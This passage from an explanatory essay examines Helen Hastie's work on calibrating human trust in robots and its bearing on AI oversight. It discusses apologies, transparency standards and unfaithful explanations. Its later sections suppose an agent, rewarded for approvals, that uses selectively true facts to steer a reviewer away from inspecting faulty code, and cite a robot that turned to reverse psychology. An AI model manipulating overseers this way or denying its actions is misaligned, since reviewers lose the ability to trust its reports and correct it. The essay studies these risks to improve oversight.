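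A later experiment set the task in a physical maze. McKenna, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind and Trust in Human-Robot Navigation*, planned to combine the task with a psychological test of how well people can take another's visual perspective. *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes the procedure. A small robot called Vector moves through a maze that the participant sees from above. At each junction, Vector announces the possible routes, listens to the participant's choice and then suggests a route itself. The participant makes the final decision.

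Vector's left may be the participant's right, so a participant who misunderstands the direction may seem to reject good advice. A robot that treated this confusion as distrust would apologise when it only needed to point more clearly. Participants choose a route both before and after the advice, so researchers can measure reliance by counting how often they switch to the robot's route. If Vector's suggestions were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and participants had some way to tell which, those with well-matched trust would switch to the right suggestions more often than to the wrong ones.

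A robot needs to estimate both how much a person trusts it and how well it will perform, then compare the two. If it expects to succeed more often than the person thinks it will, it should reassure them, and if less often, it should warn them. Hastie's maze example concerns trust that the robot has lost and must rebuild, but the same comparison should sometimes lead it to lower trust. A robot that only watched for lost trust would never lower people's expectations. It could also learn to exploit its estimate of their trust. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) found that a robot focused only on team performance resorted to reverse psychology.

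### What a repair message needs to show

An apology can restore some trust in a robot even if the robot has not improved. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a study in which participants worked with a robot on two construction tasks. In each task, the robot succeeded, then failed according to a script, then apologised with a sad face. On the first task, delivering materials, average trust was 65.3 before participants worked with the robot and 76.5 after it succeeded. After the failure, the apology brought trust back up to 65.6. This recovered 44% of the loss, which implies a low of about 57. The robot failed again on the second task, and its apology recovered 38% of the lost trust.

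Because the failures were scripted, neither apology could reflect a repair. But trust had fallen by almost 20 points after one failure, and it's impossible to tell from the scores whether that was an overreaction that the apology partly corrected. Expressive faces can also reduce trust. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes an experiment in which 50 people lost more trust in an expressive humanoid than in an emotionless one after identical errors. In both cases, a robot's manner affected trust without changing its ability.

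*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats a person's trust in a delivery robot as either high or low and estimates how likely it is to change. A successful delivery raised low trust to high with a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.1 for the most effective message, a long explanation after a failure. The researchers attribute the explanation's effect partly to details of the steps the robot was taking to fix the mistake. Denial was better at keeping high trust from falling, because it shifted the blame elsewhere, but the researchers advise against it when the robot is at fault.

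How much a message should change someone's mind depends on whether the robot would have given the same message if it had not improved. Suppose Ben thinks the underwater robot's sonar is equally likely to be working or broken. The robot completes 90% of clear-water dives with a working sonar and 50% with a broken one, so he should expect it to complete 70%. The table gives invented probabilities for what he might learn next and the completion rate he should then expect, calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

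| What Ben learns | Probability if sound | Probability if broken | Success he should now expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot apologises, as it does after every failure | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| The sonar passes a test | 95% | 10% | 86% |
| The sonar fails the test | 5% | 90% | 52% |
| The next four dives all succeed | 66% | 6% | 87% |

The automatic apology should not change Ben's estimate. A passed test is nearly as strong evidence as four successful dives, and Ben can get the result before he risks another inspection. The result is informative because the robot could have failed the test. If the robot reported only the tests it passed, Ben would still get some evidence, but he would need to know that a missing report meant a failure.

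Kox's guide gave only a cause in its message. To justify renewed trust in its ability, it would also have had to report what had been done about the sensor and how the repaired sensor had performed on explosives like the one it missed. A promise to do better adds nothing to such a report unless the robot has kept earlier promises, which people can check only after it has had further chances to fail. If a robot's fault remains, an honest message would warn people where the fault matters. If Ben learns that the sonar now works only in clear water, he can keep using the robot there and send a diver into murky water.

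## What the argument offers AI safety and where it stops

Hastie has said little in public about preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The University of Edinburgh's *School of Informatics and the University to lead new era* (2023) announced a Generative AI Laboratory and promised that it would develop safe systems for industry and government, but Hastie's comment there is about research strengths and partnerships. The summary of her BBC Radio 4 interview, *Helen Hastie on the future of human-robot relations* (broadcast 21 April 2026), mentions her hopes for "useful, reliable and ultimately trustworthy robots". Neither page gives her views on regulating language models or on catastrophic risk, and she does not appear to have published any. Applying her argument to AI safety is therefore an inference from her work on robots, and she might not accept it.

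However, she helped write a technical standard that covers chatbots as well as robots and extends her concern with transparency to people other than the user.

### A standard for transparency

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which Hastie wrote with 12 others, describes the draft standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards. Hastie is also an author of the final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). IEEE published it in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021, and anyone can read it for free (IEEE, 2022). The standard is still active, and IEEE lists no amendments.

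The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the recipient can understand. Five groups are entitled to it: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues give simplified versions of two of these scales for robots.

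| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
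| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

From level 2 upwards, each level for investigators includes the one before. Suppose the underwater robot inspects a pipe and reports that it is sound, but the pipe later leaks. At level 4, the log would contain the sonar readings, the operator's commands and the robot's movements, each with a date and time. It would also contain the robot's decision to pass the pipe and its reason, perhaps that the echo matched an intact pipe. Investigators could compare that reason with the readings. If the readings showed a crack, the robot misinterpreted them. If they were blank, the sonar had probably failed and the stated reason was wrong. Ben, who had only the robot's report, could not have told these cases apart.

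This gives Hastie's principle a way to find out how much trust a machine deserves, which her experiments mostly lacked. Certifiers can examine the evidence before anyone uses the machine, and investigators can examine it after an accident. Users do not have to examine it themselves if they can rely on the certifiers and investigators.

But an assessor applying the standard checks only whether a feature is present, not whether anyone's trust is appropriate. In the 2023 experiment by Robb and colleagues, an account of the robot's actions and history made people more confident in their diagnosis without making it more accurate. A robot that gave such accounts might be rated level 3 for transparency to users, because the simplified wording of that level requires only "an explanation of its previous action". The standard's definition of transparency is stricter, since it requires information about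 causes. Winfield and colleagues ask when transparency might lead to over-confidence, and cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which tools for explaining a machine-learning model made people over-confident in it.

Compliance is also easy to achieve, because a system only has to reach level 1 for one group. A robot with a user manual and no recording device would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and that an assessment should state the level for every group. Their fictional example is RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot. It reaches level 2 for users, certifiers, investigators and lawyers, but only level 1 for the public, which it meets by announcing that it is a robot when it wakes.

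The working group deliberately excluded artificial general intelligence. It did look some way ahead, since the two functions for answering users' questions were beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. Language models now answer such questions fluently, but it is much harder to establish whether their answers are honest, as the standard requires.

### Overseers who have to say no

Many plans for AI safety rely on human oversight, in which a person reviews what an AI system does and can stop or correct it. An overseer can make either of the two errors Hastie describes. One who over-trusts the system approves its mistakes, and one who under-trusts it rejects good work or spends so long checking that the system saves no time.

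An explanation's value to an overseer depends on how it affects her decisions about both sound and faulty work. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 changes to a company's software, 80 sound and 20 faulty. The invented figures below show how a reviewer might decide with no explanation, with one written to persuade her, and with one that helps her tell sound changes from faulty ones.

| Explanation | Sound changes approved (of 80) | Faulty changes approved (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
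| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56 | 8 | 68 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Informative | 72 | 3 | 89 |

The persuasive explanation leads the reviewer to approve 90% of all changes. Because most of the changes are sound, she makes 74 correct decisions instead of 68, and an experimenter who looked only at that total would recommend the explanation. But she also approves more than twice as many faulty changes. If one of those could shut down a hospital's records, she was more useful without the explanation.

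Experiments on AI advice suggest that this is a real risk. When Palod and colleagues tested one-sided explanations in 2026, people accepted the system's right and wrong answers alike, much as they did with the persuasive explanations in the table. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier studies of language models and reports that written explanations raise trust, but that the effect depends more on how the explanations are presented than on whether they are correct. Other studies in the review showed people a model's step-by-step reasoning. When the reasoning was correct, people trusted the model more, felt more confident in their decisions and were more willing to take its advice.

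That last result is encouraging about under-trust, but it does not establish that visible reasoning helps people reject advice when the reasoning is wrong. An overseer has to accept good advice and reject bad advice. According to the review, displaying the reasoning does not guarantee calibrated trust. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps with oversight should therefore report the two middle columns of the table separately and include a group that gets no explanation.

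### When the explanation is wrong

Hastie's argument assumes that the explanation is true. That assumption was safe, or nearly safe, in her group's experiments, because experts supplied MIRIAM's reasons and the researchers who wrote the explanations for the 2023 study knew why each mission had failed. When a language model explains its own behaviour, the explanation isn't written by someone who knows the cause.

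*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) distinguishes several qualities an explanation can have. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its result. A truthful one agrees with the facts, and a plausible one is understandable and convincing to its audience. An explanation can have any of these without the others.

Imagine a hospital triage system that misreads a patient's temperature of 39.5°C as 36.5°C, sends him home, and says it did so because his temperature was 36.5°C. The explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning but false, and a nurse with a thermometer will catch the mistake. Now imagine that the system sends a second patient home because he arrived late at night, when most patients in its training data were discharged, but says it did so because his temperature was normal. The nurse checks his temperature, finds that it is normal, and trusts the system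 more. She still doesn't know that the system discharges patients because they arrive late, which may send home someone seriously ill the following night.

The second case is worse for Hastie's argument. Checking the stated facts protects people from false explanations, but an explanation that is truthful though unfaithful will pass every such check. It may even improve the nurse's score on the kind of questionnaire used in the robot studies, because she would report that she clearly understood how the system works when she didn't. According to the review in *Surfacing Neural Activations*, unfaithful explanations have increased people's trust in AI.

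MIRIAM's reasons may not have been faithful either, because the expert who supplied them had watched the vehicle and not its software. But an expert's mistake stays the same from one mission to the next, so engineers can find and correct it. A language model generates a new answer each time and may give different reasons for the same behaviour. It may also misreport the behaviour itself, for instance by denying something it did.

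A log like the one IEEE 7001 prescribes for investigators would help them detect an agent's false denials, provided the agent could not alter it, because it would record the agent's commands independently of the agent's own account. Reasons are harder to log. Winfield and colleagues note that level 4 requires access to the internal processes of a robot's control system. They also report that their working group disagreed over whether information should come with an interpretation, since a system that interprets its own behaviour can introduce errors or bias. A log could record every internal calculation of a neural network and investigators might still be unable to say why the system acted as it did.

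Instead of relying on a model's self-descriptions, an interface can show people something measured inside the model. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* tested an interface that displays a language model's activations, the internal values it computes as it produces text, during a conversation. The display improved users' calibration to drift, meaning changes in the model's behaviour as the conversation goes on. The display is closer to a measurement than to an explanation, and someone still has to decide what each activation represents. A wrong label would mislead people too, but researchers can check it against the model's behaviour without relying on the model's description of itself.

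Stated confidence has a similar weakness. A language model can easily label its confidence as MIRIAM did, but *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) describes the calibration of language models as hard to quantify and generally quite poor, especially for computer code, which many robots now use them to write. A user who believed such a model's confidence labels exactly would be as badly calibrated as the model.

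### When the system wants approval

A robot that calibrates a person's trust, as Hastie's project proposed, needs an estimate of that trust and an accurate estimate of its own chances of success. A system would need the same two estimates to exploit the person.

Suppose the reviewer of software changes from the earlier example closely inspects any change that she thinks has less than an 80% chance of being sound. The agent gives the next change a 60% chance and estimates that she gives it 75%. An agent built to calibrate her trust would warn her that the change is less likely to be sound than she thinks. An agent that training had rewarded for approvals would only need to raise her estimate by five points to avoid a close inspection. It could do so by truthfully telling her that the change had passed all 12 tests, without mentioning that none of them covered the code that the change altered.

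This can happen without anyone intending it. The robot in the study by Yu and colleagues began using reverse psychology while optimizing only for team performance. Rewards for user satisfaction or continued use could have the same effect. Hastie's aim of greater adoption also needs care, because rewarding a system for being adopted favors behavior that produces over-trust rather than under-trust.

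The transparency standard rules out such conduct in principle. Winfield and colleagues explain that "honest" information must be neither false nor deceptive, so the remark about the 12 tests would not qualify. They also quote a principle of robotics from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council that designers should not make robots that deceptively exploit vulnerable users. But an assessor who read the remark would find nothing false in it. RoboTED's announcement that it is a robot would not solve the problem either, because people can know they are talking to a machine and still be misled by its selection of facts.

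The effect of the messages is easier to test. If the reviewer approves more faulty changes when she reads the agent's messages than when she does not, they are harming oversight, whatever produced them. Developers can also keep the estimate of trust from the part of the system that writes explanations, so that wary and credulous reviewers get the same report. The robot could then no longer reassure a person who was too cautious, which was much of what Hastie's group hoped to gain. That seems a lot to give up for little protection when a robot is giving directions in a maze, but the risk of sharing the estimate would be hard to justify with an agent that could alter its own monitoring.

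### Should users or developers do more?

People who accept all this may still disagree about where the effort should go. One view is that calibrating users' trust is a necessary part of safety, because no developer can make a system reliable at everything and someone has to decide when to use it. The alternative is to certify the system in advance, which is especially difficult for AI that people can put to almost any use. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this difficulty and the unpredictability of large language models among emerging challenges. It adds that existing toolkits often require complex and costly audits, and that small and medium-sized firms adopt these toolkits unevenly.

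Testing each output would be another way to avoid over-trust. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* mentions a proposal to test outputs instead of having humans check them, but points out that this is not always possible, particularly with robots. A robot that lifts patients out of bed, for example, cannot try the lift on the patient first, whereas a programmer can run code in isolation before using it. Even safety evidence gathered in advance applies only to particular conditions, and a user who does not know those conditions might use the system outside them.

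The opposing view is that calibrating trust shifts the burden to users, and that developers should first make their systems trustworthy and prove it. They could do so with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) recalls the Uber self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the suspension of Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023 after a series of injuries to pedestrians. Herzberg was crossing the road, and correcting her opinion of self-driving cars could not have protected her, because it had no bearing on what the car did. The car had a human operator who could intervene, so better oversight might have saved her, but her safety should not have depended on it.

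Users also see too few tasks to judge how often rare failures happen. Suppose an overseer has watched an AI agent complete 200 tasks without a serious incident. An agent that fails seriously once in 1,000 tasks would have an 82% chance of producing that record, and one that fails once in 10,000 would have a 98% chance. She can therefore barely tell from experience which agent she has, even though one is ten times as likely to fail seriously. A developer who ran 30,000 realistic tests would expect about 30 serious failures from the first agent and 3 from the second. Explanations of individual tasks cannot replace that evidence, and probably only the developer has the means to collect it.

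This seems decisive for failures that are rare and severe, or that fall on people who never chose to use the system. Developers should have to show that the risk is acceptable before anyone is asked to trust the system. Calibration helps more with frequent, recoverable failures, such as those of a robot that works well in clear water and badly in murky water, because users see them often enough to learn from them and can act on what they learn. The TAS programme's aim of systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice" sensibly puts trustworthiness before trust. Hastie's experiments are almost entirely about trust in practice, and they start from a machine that at worst stops or gives bad advice.
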